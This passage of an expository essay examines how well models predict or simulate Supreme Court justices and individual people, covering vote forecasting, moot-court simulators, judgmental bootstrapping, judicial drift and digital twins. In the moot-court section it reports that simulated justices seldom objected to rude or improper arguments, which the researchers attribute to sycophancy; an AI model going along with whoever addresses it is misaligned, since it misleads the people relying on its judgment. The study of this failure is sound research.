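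Disguising the cases is one way to test for memory. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) used a language model to replace case names and citations with invented ones, leaving the facts unchanged. This test is less useful for famous cases, which a model could recognize from the facts alone.

The safest test is to forecast a case before the Court decides it. The four models in Stillwell and Harrington's study came out before the 2025 term began, so their training couldn't have included its decisions. Stiglitz has been publishing live forecasts for that term. In a smaller trial, the National Law Review published predictions for *Chatrie*, the cellphone-location case, while it was still pending. Three commercial legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, received the same case materials after oral argument. All three predicted a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The ruling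 went in that direction, contrary to the press forecast after the argument, but always predicting "reverse" would have given the same answer.

### Simulating a justice's questions

A stand-in for a justice might also need to take part in oral argument. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could produce a named justice's next remark, mainly to help lawyers rehearse. Using transcripts from 62 cases argued in 2024, they gave each model the facts, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who spoke next. In some versions the prompt also described the justice's philosophy and politics, and in others the model could search the case documents and look up the justice's voting record.

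The researchers tested realism in two ways. They first showed people pairs of remarks, some real and some simulated, and asked which was more realistic. With a tie counted as half a win, the best simulator won 56 percent of its comparisons, and the justices' real remarks won 41 percent. The researchers caution that this doesn't make the models better than the justices. They had instructed the models to probe the lawyer's argument, whereas a real justice sometimes makes a dull remark about procedure. None of the people who compared the remarks had argued before an appeals court.

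For the second test, the researchers changed the lawyer's last statement so that the lawyer was rude to the Court, made political remarks the justice would be known to dislike, or suddenly argued for the other side. A real justice would be expected to object. Even the best simulators objected to fewer than 40 percent of the rude statements, and the models hardly ever objected to the other two kinds. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with whoever is speaking to them. People who saw only the ordinary questions could easily have missed this failure to object.

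Neither test shows that the questions fit the particular justice. The realism raters chose the more plausible remark but didn't have to work out whose it was. Other results suggest the fit was loose. Adding a justice's profile to the prompt did not noticeably change how hostile or friendly the questions were, although GPT-4o's simulated Roberts did ask more neutral questions than its simulated Alito, as in real arguments. The simulators also asked a narrower range of questions than the justices do, and largely left out jokes and remarks meant for other justices.

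A simulator that only loosely matches each justice may still be good enough for rehearsing a hearing. When the researchers pooled repeated runs for all nine justices, five of the eight simulators each raised some aspect of more than 60 percent of the legal issues that came up in the real hearings. A lawyer who practises with one of these five will have met many of the difficult points in advance, even if the wrong simulated justice raised them.

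## How far people differ from themselves

Every accuracy figure so far counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the justice's actual vote. That is too strict if the justice might have voted differently on another day. Goldberg (1970) writes in *Man Versus Model of Man* that boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction lead clinicians to judge an identical case differently when they see it again. A model built from a person's past decisions can't account for these day-to-day changes.

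### Agreeing with oneself

Self-consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Suppose a judge would decide a certain close case for the defendant 80 percent of the time and for the prosecution 20 percent of the time, depending on mood or chance. If the judge decided it twice, without remembering the first decision, there is a 0.64 chance (0.8²) that both decisions would favour the defendant and a 0.04 chance (0.2²) that both would favour the prosecution. The judge's self-consistency is therefore 68 percent, but a model that always predicts a decision for the defendant would be right 80 percent of the time.

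The model predicts a judge's decision better than the judge's own earlier decision does, because the model always gives the judge's usual answer, while the earlier decision had a 20 percent chance of being the unusual one.

Normalised accuracy is a model's agreement with a person divided by the person's self-consistency. Here it is 0.80/0.68, or 118 percent. The table shows the best score a model could get without knowing the person's mood.

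| Chance of the usual answer | Self-consistency | Best accuracy | Best normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 115% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 121% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 118% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 110% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some researchers report normalised accuracy for digital twins, which are language models given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. The adjustment is reasonable, since 68 percent accuracy is poor for someone who always gives the same answers and respectable for someone who often changes them. But a model can score 100 percent and still have room to improve. Suppose a judge has an 80 percent leaning in each of 100 close cases, and the model predicts the usual answer in 80 of them and the opposite in the other 20. On average it will be right in 64 of the first group and four of the second, so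 its accuracy is 68 percent. The judge would also repeat their own answers 68 percent of the time, which makes the normalised accuracy 100 percent. The judge's departures from their usual answers are scattered across all kinds of cases, but the model's 20 mistakes could all be in cases about police searches, where it would consistently get the judge's leaning wrong.

The result also depends on how long the researcher waits before asking again, because people may remember what they said after ten minutes and may have changed their minds after ten years.

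Nobody can calculate normalised accuracy for a justice, because a justice hardly ever votes twice on the same case. Stiglitz's model predicted 74 percent of the votes correctly in the 2024 term, and we can't tell how many of the remaining 26 points a better model could gain. The winner of the FantasySCOTUS league predicted 484 of 495 votes correctly that term, so chance can't have decided many votes after the players made their final forecasts. Chance could still have mattered earlier, for example in how the oral argument went.

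### Formulas that do better than the experts they copy

If inconsistency makes an expert's judgments worse, a consistent copy of the expert might do better. Psychologists have tested this with a method called judgmental bootstrapping, which J. Scott Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes as translating an expert's rules into a quantitative model. It has four steps:

1. Give the expert many cases, each described by the same set of numbers.
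2. Record the expert's judgment of each case.
3. Use linear regression to find the weighted sum of the numbers that comes closest to reproducing those judgments.
4. Use the weighted sum in place of the expert.

The formula contains no information about what actually happened in the cases. It can learn only from the expert, including the expert's misconceptions.

Goldberg tried this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated the same 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg could check the ratings because the patients' hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as psychotic or neurotic. The correlation with diagnosis was 0.28 for the typical psychologist's ratings and 0.31 for the typical formula's.

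The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist each was modeled on. When Goldberg fitted each formula to half of the patients and tested it on the other half, 86 percent of the formulas still did better than their psychologist. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, 72 percent did.

Goldberg used an equation from earlier research to explain when a formula will win. It has four ingredients:

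- *R*ₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores matches the diagnoses.
- *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum matches the psychologist's ratings.
- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the psychologist noticed something useful that a weighted sum can't express.

The formula's correlation with the diagnoses is *GR*ₑ. The psychologist's is

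*GR*ₑ*R*ₛ + *C*√(1 − *R*ₑ²)√(1 − *R*ₛ²).

On average, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with a perfectly consistent formula therefore added 0.68 × 0.46 × (1 − 0.77), or about 0.07, to accuracy. Discarding whatever the psychologist knew beyond the weighted sum reduced accuracy by a little under 0.05. The difference is the small improvement that Goldberg observed.

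Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked even better, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. This fits the explanation, because individual lapses largely cancel out in an average, so the formula has little noise to remove.

### Has the formula captured the expert?

Several researchers concluded that bootstrapping works because the formula extracts an expert's underlying policy from erratic behaviour. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this idea. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 formulas with randomly chosen weights for each of five earlier studies. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that a better test score, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. If the experts' policies mattered, formulas fitted to the experts should have beaten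 the random ones.

The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome.

| What people were predicting | Experts or other judges | Formulas fitted to them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
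| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The fourth row comes from a study that Dawes published in 1971. The University of Oregon's psychology department had chosen its graduate students partly on their test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Dawes compared the admissions committee's ratings with the ratings that the faculty later gave the same students. A formula fitted to the committee's judgments did better than the committee, but simply adding up the three standardised measures did much better than either. (The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year.)

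In all five studies, the fitted formulas predicted outcomes better than the people did, and in three of them formulas with random weights did better still. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. A formula with random weights can't represent anyone in particular, so if it predicts outcomes as well as a formula fitted to a certain psychologist, accurate predictions are no evidence that the fitted formula has captured how that psychologist thinks.

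Bootstrapping's advantage over people has been easier to reproduce. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined results from many studies with a mathematical analysis and concluded that bootstrapping slightly improves judgments under almost any realistic conditions. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms and the formulas about 72 percent. But Dawes adds that Goldberg reanalysed the data in 1976, after noticing that many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After Goldberg rescaled them, 72 percent of the formulas beat their loan officers.

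The largest of these reviews, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), is a working paper covering almost 320,000 judgments in 259 task environments. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 environments.) On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, and the formulas correlated 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the second figure from the equation above instead of testing the formulas on new cases, so it probably overstates the formulas' accuracy.

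They also found that formulas had less of an advantage when people were experienced and when they had to find the relevant information for themselves. Both conditions apply to a justice reading briefs. A more basic difference is that we can check a judgment about a patient against the diagnosis, and one about a firm against whether it went bankrupt, but when a model and a justice vote differently, no later event shows which vote was better.

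### A truer copy or a tidier person

One view is that a model without a person's lapses is more faithful to the person than the person's own decisions. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Dudycha and Naylor, who thought that people tend to form correct strategies but follow them inconsistently. They recommended that, once a person's strategy is known, the person should be "replaced by his own strategy". If a judge gives longer sentences when tired, for example, the judge would presumably not endorse the extra months, so a model that leaves them out is closer to what the judge was trying to do.

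The opposing view is that the model describes someone more consistent than the real person. Some of the variation that a formula leaves out as noise is judgment it can't represent. Goldberg's positive value of *C* is direct evidence of this, since the part of the ratings that the formulas left out was slightly related to the true diagnoses. Sandra Day O'Connor's different votes in *Grutter* and *Gratz* would also count as random variation under the 2002 trees, because the six recorded facts were the same in both cases, but she was distinguishing between two admissions systems.

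Even real noise affects the people whose cases are decided. If 100 defendants bring the close case described earlier, the judge will rule against about 20 of them, and a model that always gives the usual answer will rule against none. A model could instead copy the judge's variability by ruling for the defendant at random 80 percent of the time. It would then produce the right mix of decisions but match the judge in only 68 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for the model that always gives the usual answer.

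Nobody deserves to win a case because a judge was tired, so the first view is right about lapses that the person would disown. But the decisions alone don't show which of them were mistakes, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planner and reward function. If the person is available, a researcher could show them the cases where the model's answer differed from theirs and ask which answer they stand by. If not, the stand-in can at least give a probability, such as 80 percent, instead of a firm answer, so that others know the case was close.

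### Justices who changed their minds

Random lapses matter less as the record grows, because they tend to cancel out, but drift, a lasting change in how a person decides, can make a longer record more misleading. Many people have assumed that justices are too settled in their views to drift. When George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers to the Supreme Court in 2005, he promised that she would have the same philosophy in 20 years.

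Counting votes is a poor way to check whether a justice's views have changed. If she sides with defendants in one of ten search cases in one term and nine of ten in the next, she may have become more liberal, or her view of searches may be the same and the lower courts may have sent up different kinds of rulings. In the first term, they might have excluded evidence that she thought the police had obtained fairly, and in the second, admitted evidence from searches that she thought went too far.

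In *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007) used Martin–Quinn scores, which estimate each case's position separately from the justices' positions. They studied the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms between 1937 and 2005. Twelve moved left, seven moved right, and three moved in both directions at different times. Only Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart and Clarence Thomas stayed roughly where they were.

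Harry Blackmun moved especially far. His score was 1.86 in his first term and averaged −0.19 over the rest of his career, on a scale where the standard deviation across all justices is about 2. In 1972 he dissented when the Court struck down existing death-penalty laws in *Furman v. Georgia*, and in 1976 he voted to uphold new ones in *Gregg v. Georgia*. Epstein and colleagues estimate that he would probably have joined the majority in *Furman* if the case had come up in 1976, and would probably have voted against the new laws after 1985. In 1994 he wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death".

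Blackmun maintained that the Court had moved and he hadn't. The scores can't completely rule this out, because they treat any shift shared by all the justices as a change in the cases. But changes in his colleagues don't easily explain why he voted to uphold death-penalty laws and later rejected the death penalty altogether.

William Rehnquist is a less obvious example. His score in 1975 was 4.22, further to the right than Thomas's 3.45 in 2004. He began moving left in 1986, when he became chief justice, and the random forest of Katz and colleagues began to predict him less well at the same time. According to the estimates, he would have voted against the law school's admissions programme in *Grutter* at any point in his career. But in *Shafer v. South Carolina*, a 2001 case about what jurors must know before they choose a death sentence, he voted for the defendant, and he would probably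 have voted for the state before the early 1990s.

Antonin Scalia also moved significantly, in his case to the right, but this rarely changed his predicted vote because he was already to the right of the cutpoint in most of the cases that the researchers examined. A statistically clear drift may therefore have little effect on a forecast, while a smaller drift by a justice near the middle could change the outcome of a case. Epstein and colleagues think O'Connor would probably have voted the other way in *Grutter*, which was decided 5–4, if she had kept the views of her early years on the Court.

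### Forecasting a career from its first year

Commentators often try to predict a new justice's career from the first term or two. Epstein, Quinn and colleagues (2008), in *On the perils of drawing inferences about Supreme Court justices*, tested how well this works on the same 26 justices. For each later term, they calculated the probability that a justice was more conservative than in the first term. They counted the difference as significant if the probability was above 97.5 or below 2.5 percent.

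For 22 of the 26 justices, the first term was a poor guide to most later terms. Eleven became more liberal, nine became more conservative, and Rehnquist and William O. Douglas did both. The four exceptions were Murphy, Stewart, Anthony Kennedy and Warren Burger. Only Murphy and Stewart were also stable in the 2007 study, which looked for movement at any point in a career. That study classed Thomas as stable, while the later one found him more conservative than in his first term, so the evidence that most justices drift is stronger than the evidence for any list of those who don't.

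David Souter changed almost immediately after joining the Supreme Court. In his second term, he joined the 5–4 majority in *Lee v. Weisman*, which barred prayers led by clergy at public school graduations. Epstein and colleagues estimate that he would probably have voted to allow the prayer if the case had come a year earlier, and his vote might then have reversed the result.

Evidence from before a justice's appointment also becomes less useful with time. The 2007 study used newspaper editorials about nominees to predict their Martin–Quinn scores. For Blackmun's first term, the prediction was 1.69, close to his actual score of 1.86. Across all the justices, the typical error grew by 37 percent, from 1.02 points in the first term to 1.40 in the tenth.

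Epstein and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which direction a justice would drift, so their findings don't give a forecaster a way to correct for it. They mention several possible influences, including earlier work in the executive branch and having lived outside Washington before joining the Court, but don't establish that any of them causes drift.

### Old votes and recent votes

Anyone building a stand-in has to decide how much weight to give old decisions. Suppose a justice casts 56 votes a term and moves steadily from 30 percent liberal votes to 60 percent over 20 terms. The full record of 1,120 votes averages 45 percent liberal, which is precise but 15 points below the justice's current rate. The last two terms give about the right rate, but with only 112 votes the margin of error is around nine points either way. The margin is much larger for any single subject, such as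 the death penalty, on which the Court may decide only a few cases a term.

The random walk in the Martin–Quinn model is one compromise, since it gives old votes less weight as time passes. But the right step size differs between justices. Stewart's early votes would have remained a good guide for years, while Souter's would have been out of date within a term or two.

The most recent version of a person may not always be the one to copy. Blackmun once said he would be disappointed in a justice who didn't grow and develop on the Court, which suggests that he saw at least some change as learning. If so, he would want a stand-in to follow his later views. But if a justice's views changed because of failing health or pressure from colleagues, that would be a reason to copy the earlier views instead. The scores don't distinguish between these causes of change.

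The problem gets worse once a model has replaced the person, because the person no longer casts votes that could show further changes in their views. A model trained on Blackmun's votes up to *Gregg* would probably have kept voting to uphold death-penalty laws into the 1990s. Without his later votes, nobody could have shown that it no longer matched him.

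## Whether the model knows the person or only the type

A model can match many of a justice's votes without containing anything specific to that justice. In the 2024 term, six of the nine justices were Republican appointees. A model that used only the appointing president's party, and predicted a conservative vote from all six in every divided case, would often be right about each of them.

The always-reverse rule can't show this, because it ignores the justices. A stand-in for one person should be compared with a stricter baseline, a model given only the person's group, such as their party, their court, or people of the same age, sex and education. Any accuracy the stand-in adds to that baseline comes from information about the individual.

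### What three points are worth

If a model predicts 80 percent of a justice's votes correctly, and a model given only the justice's party predicts 77 percent, information about the individual accounts for three of the 80 points.

The party model gets 23 of 100 votes wrong, and these are the votes in which the justice departed from what the party would suggest. The individual model might correct six of them and get three votes wrong that the party model had right, for a total of 80 correct (77 + 6 − 3). It would still miss the other 17 departures, so when a vote depends on the justice's own view rather than the party's, this stand-in is right about a quarter of the time.

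A gap of three points is also hard to detect. If the two models disagree on nine votes in every 100, as they do here, it takes about 380 votes to distinguish the gap from chance, and a justice needs nearly seven terms to cast that many.

The gap also depends on how much information the group model is given. Describing the group as "Republican appointees" leaves more for information about the individual judge to explain than describing it as "Republican appointees who were once prosecutors". A reported gain therefore means little unless the researcher reports what information the baseline had.

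Martin–Quinn scores predict justices' votes much better than the appointing president's party does, so there are individual differences for a model to find. It is harder to tell whether language models pick up these differences or rely on party.

### Party lines on the Supreme Court

Stillwell and Harrington tested four general models on the October 2025 term and concluded that much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds.

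This mistake is hard to see in the usual scores. If the Court reverses 9–0 but a model predicted a 6–3 reversal with the three liberals in dissent, the model gets a perfect score for Clarence Thomas's vote, even though it misjudged the kind of case.

Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes an informal test with a similar result. The author gave a popular AI model the briefs from each case of the 2024 term. The model predicted unanimous decisions in 21 percent of the cases, compared with an actual share of 42 percent, and 6–3 splits in 42 percent, compared with an actual 15 percent. A stand-in for Elena Kagan that made the same error would dissent in many cases where the real Kagan joined a unanimous decision.

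### One judge's rulings or everyone's

French family courts allow a different check because many judges there decide the same kind of dispute. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) asked whether a model trained on one judge's rulings predicts better than a model trained on the rulings of many. The data were 18,937 appeal rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law has no presumption in favour of the mother, the father or shared custody, so judges have plenty of room to apply their own views.

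Thirteen judges had each made more than 300 of these rulings. Zambrano trained a separate specialist model on each judge's rulings, using code names because French law forbids profiling named judges. Zambrano also trained a generalist model on the 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. For both the specialists and the generalist, a language model first turned each judgment into a list of facts, such as what each parent had asked for, any history of abuse, and how close together the parents lived. Standard statistical methods then predicted the outcome from those facts. Zambrano kept a fifth of each group's rulings for testing.

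About two-thirds of the children went to live with their mother. To avoid rewarding a model that always predicted this, Zambrano averaged the F1 scores for the three possible outcomes. The best specialist scored 92.9 and the best generalist 82.6. Zambrano used three statistical methods with two training settings each, which gave six comparisons. Depending on the comparison, between six and eleven of the 13 specialists beat the generalist.

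This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of those scores comes from a different set of cases. The top score rests on 63 rulings by a judge whose cases may have been easier. The scores also varied with the method and settings, ranging from 72 to 87 on the same 100 rulings for the judge code-named Hauynes. The person-versus-type test requires the specialist and the generalist to predict the same judge's cases. Zambrano did try each model on other judges' rulings, and concluded that the patterns learned from one judge don't transfer to others.

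Another problem is that the facts came from the judgments, which the judge wrote after deciding. A judge who has ruled for the mother may describe the father's fitness as a parent less favourably, so a specialist model could be learning how that judge writes up a result.

US federal trial courts assign cases to judges at random, which makes it easier to separate the judge's effect on the outcome from the effect of the case itself. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, collected 112,312 civil cases decided by 2,394 of these judges. Plaintiffs won about a quarter of the cases, but one judge ruled for the plaintiff in 107 of 158 cases and another in 20 of 330. Differences between regions and periods explain some of this spread.

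Mahari and Lera then tried to predict judges' decisions from the precedents they had cited early in their careers:

1. For each judge, they took the first tenth of the judge's cases and counted the citations to 2,403 widely cited precedents.
2. They compressed these counts into 30 numbers that summarize the judge's citing habits.
3. They trained a model to predict the judge's later decisions from those numbers, separately for each type of lawsuit.

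The test cases were balanced so that plaintiffs won half of them, which means a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. When the model was most confident, it was right more than 65 percent of the time. Overall, it did about as well as a model that used the judge's party, gender, workload and past rulings.

Mahari and Lera also checked 224 judges one by one. By chance, about 11 should have been significantly more predictable than a coin toss and about 11 significantly less. In fact, 22 were more predictable and two were less. After correcting for testing so many judges, they estimate that early citations significantly predict the decisions of 6 to 8 percent of judges. Others may have habits too weak for the test to detect. With 50 test decisions, for example, a judge's result is significant only if the model gets more than about 62 percent right.

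Even for the predictable judges, the citations may reveal a type of judge rather than the individual. Judges in different regions rely on different precedents, so a citation record can show which court a judge sits on. Mahari and Lera acknowledge that this probably affects their results. The record also partly reflects biographical facts about the judge.

Real differences between judges can also be very simple. In Mahari and Lera's biographical model for civil rights cases, the most useful input was how often the judge had previously ruled for plaintiffs. That rate is specific to the judge, but a stand-in that relied on it alone would reproduce the judge's tilt towards one side, not how the judge tells a good claim from a bad one.

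### A legal philosophy without a name

A justice's legal philosophy is closer to a reason for a vote. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested whether knowing that philosophy helps a model predict the justice. They used 489 Supreme Court cases from 2005 to 2025, each with one majority opinion and one dissent.

A language model first read a justice's earlier opinions and classified each on 14 questions, including whether judges should follow the text of a law or its purpose and whether the meaning of the Constitution is fixed or evolves. The averages across the opinions were the justice's profile. A model then received the facts of a new case, the central legal question and the profile, but not the justice's name, and predicted whether the justice would answer yes or no.

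In each of 110 test cases, the models predicted how the author of the majority opinion and the author of the dissent would answer. Those two justices gave opposite answers. Without a profile, a model has the same information about both, so it gives the same answer twice and is right exactly half the time. With profiles, ten recent models averaged 61.7 percent accuracy, a gain of 11.7 points. The gain ranged from 1.5 points for GPT-5.6-Luna to 21.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

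| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the majority opinion | 91% | 83% |
| Author of the dissent | 9% | 41% |
| Both together | 50% | 62% |

Zheng and colleagues explain that the models did so well on majority opinions without a profile because they mostly recalled what the Court had decided. The profiles helped them recognize many dissenters, but even with a profile, the average model gave most dissenters the majority's answer.

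One of the 14 questions asks whether the justice leans conservative or liberal. Zheng and colleagues removed it to test whether the profiles were only indicating the justice's party. The gain fell only from 11.9 to 10.1 points, using profiles that gave recent opinions more weight, which suggests that the other questions add information of their own. But their answers are also related to politics. Justices who think the Constitution's meaning is fixed are mostly conservatives, so a model could infer a justice's side from the remaining answers. If it also remembered that the case had split the Court along party lines, it could predict the vote from that side alone.

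The 50 percent baseline contains no information about the justice's group, so comparing against it can't show whether the model's predictions depend on the individual or only on the group. A better control would give the model the average profile of the justices appointed by the same party. Any further gain from replacing that average with the justice's own profile would come from information about the individual.

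### The leaning a persona has to overcome

A persona is a description of someone for the model to imitate, and it has to move the model away from its default answers. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured these defaults by asking 40 models to decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, without saying which one. They then combined the models' votes with those of 16 real justices and estimated ideal points for all of them on one scale.

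Every model on the scale was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and none was close to Antonin Scalia, Thomas or Samuel Alito. The most liberal models were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson. A persona for Thomas therefore has to move a model much further than a persona for Kagan. If the prompt moves it only part of the way, the simulated Thomas will be too moderate, and the errors will fall in the cases where Thomas differs most from his colleagues.

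Much of this leaning seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues asked three models survey questions about policy before and after that training. The raw versions were mostly near the political centre, while the chat versions answered much like strong Democrats. The models took these positions in an assigned role, and the results don't show how far a detailed persona could shift them.

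In an earlier study, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that researchers had run on professional judges and students, this time with GPT-4o, now an old model. Sympathy for a party influenced the judges, but GPT-4o, like the students, followed precedent and ignored sympathy. None of the prompts that Posner and Saran tried made it decide more like a judge, so in that experiment the model did not reproduce even the typical judge's decisions.

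### Digital twins of ordinary people

Researchers can ask ordinary people any question, including new ones, so they can run the person-versus-type test directly. Most recent work uses digital twins. In an influential early study, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 1,000 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The twins reached a normalised accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) call this result encouraging but point out that the data aren't public. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered.

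Toubia and colleagues followed in 2025 with a public dataset, Twin-2K-500. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Twins built from these answers predicted other answers by the same people with 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent after normalisation. But Toubia and colleagues didn't compare the twins with a model given only each person's demographic details.

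Peng and colleagues made that comparison. They invited people from the dataset to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in place of each person. In one version it had all the person's earlier answers, in another it had 14 demographic facts, including age, income, religion and political party, and in a third it had no personal information.

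Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one-sixth and the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
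| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given more than 500 of the person's answers was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than one given only 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model given no information about the person was only 1.4 points behind. The earlier answers did improve the correlation, so the twins captured some of the differences between individuals. But a correlation of 0.2 is weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

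The twins' answers also stayed close to the model's defaults. On average, a twin's answer was 25 percent of the scale away from the real person's answer, but only 17.5 percent away from the answer the model gave with no personal information, and 13 percent from the one it gave with demographic facts alone. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their variations raised the average correlation above 0.23.

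### How an average hides the individual

A twin can score well even if it is identical for everyone. Suppose Anna and Ben each rate four statements from 1 to 7, and a model produces the same twin for both.

| Statement | Anna | Ben | Twin of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The twin's answers are off by half a point on average for both Anna and Ben, an accuracy of 92 percent. Across the four statements, they correlate at 0.99 with Anna's answers and 0.95 with Ben's. Yet they don't show which of the two agrees more with any statement. The twin scores well because Anna and Ben, like most people, agree with the first two statements and disagree with the last two.

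As this example shows, correlations across questions are easy to mistake for knowledge of a person. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues calculated their correlation this way, which helps explain why it was so much higher. Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation for twins built from Twin-2K-500 with several newer models, in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the 17 tasks they were no better than random answers would give. Accuracy was between 68 and 72 percent throughout.

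Guessing near the middle also keeps the average error low. Scores for a personality trait such as openness typically have a standard deviation of about 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model that gives everybody the average score will be wrong by only 0.6 on average, but by 1.5 for somebody two standard deviations from the average.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found errors of this kind when they separated typical people from unusual ones. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each user. They compared the results with the users' real scores, with random draws from the general population's scores, and with the models' answers when given no posts.

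For openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for the random draws. This is weak evidence that it had learned about the users from their posts, because two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had an error of only 0.47 with no posts at all. GPT-4's error also rose from about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users to 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these users scored high on openness, so a model that tends to give high scores will be roughly right about most of them and badly wrong about the rest.

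Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that "low average error is not, by itself, evidence of individualized behavior". Giving the models longer samples of a user's writing didn't reliably help. All four models are old, and all but GPT-4 are small, so current models may do better. But Zhang and Ma found that newer models also overestimated people with low scores and underestimated people with high ones.

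Peng and colleagues also found that twins were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or political views and religious habits far from the middle. Zhang and Ma describe another such group, people whose choices look irrational. In one vaccine scenario, roughly 45 percent of people typically refuse the vaccine. Across five models, only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of twins refused it, so most people who would refuse had a twin that accepted.

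The pattern is somewhat different for justices. Stiglitz's model did best on Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson, who are both near one end of the Court's ideological scale. A vote has only two possible values, and a justice near the end of the scale usually votes with the same colleagues, so the type describes that justice well. The type is a poor guide to a justice who often crosses party lines, as Sandra Day O'Connor did. In both settings, the model does poorly on the people who differ most from its default guess, and they have the most to lose from a stand-in that represents only their group.

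### When personal information does help

Accuracy can also stay almost the same when a model gets better at telling people apart. In one of their 19 studies, Peng and colleagues asked people how much they felt a lack of control. The correlation between twins and people was 0.11 with demographic facts and 0.56 with the full set of answers, but accuracy only rose from 0.89 to 0.91. For example, if two people of the same background answer 2 and 4, the demographic twins might both answer 3, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

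A model that stands in for a judge has to match how strict that judge is, as well as rank judges correctly by strictness. If it correctly ranks one judge as stricter than another but predicts that both are more lenient than they are, it will still acquit defendants whom the stricter judge would have convicted.

The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma had models predict answers to a personality test, using only the recorded answers most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as using the full record, and both worked clearly better than using demographic facts. These twins captured something about the person beyond the type, at least as measured by their correlations with individual people.

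Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, automated the choice of relevant information. Their task was to predict whether people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset would buy various products at a given price. The method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the questions to be predicted and suggests traits that might affect the answers.
2. For each trait, it looks for evidence in a person's other answers. The researchers keep the trait only if this evidence improves predictions for a small development group, here 20 people and 20 products.
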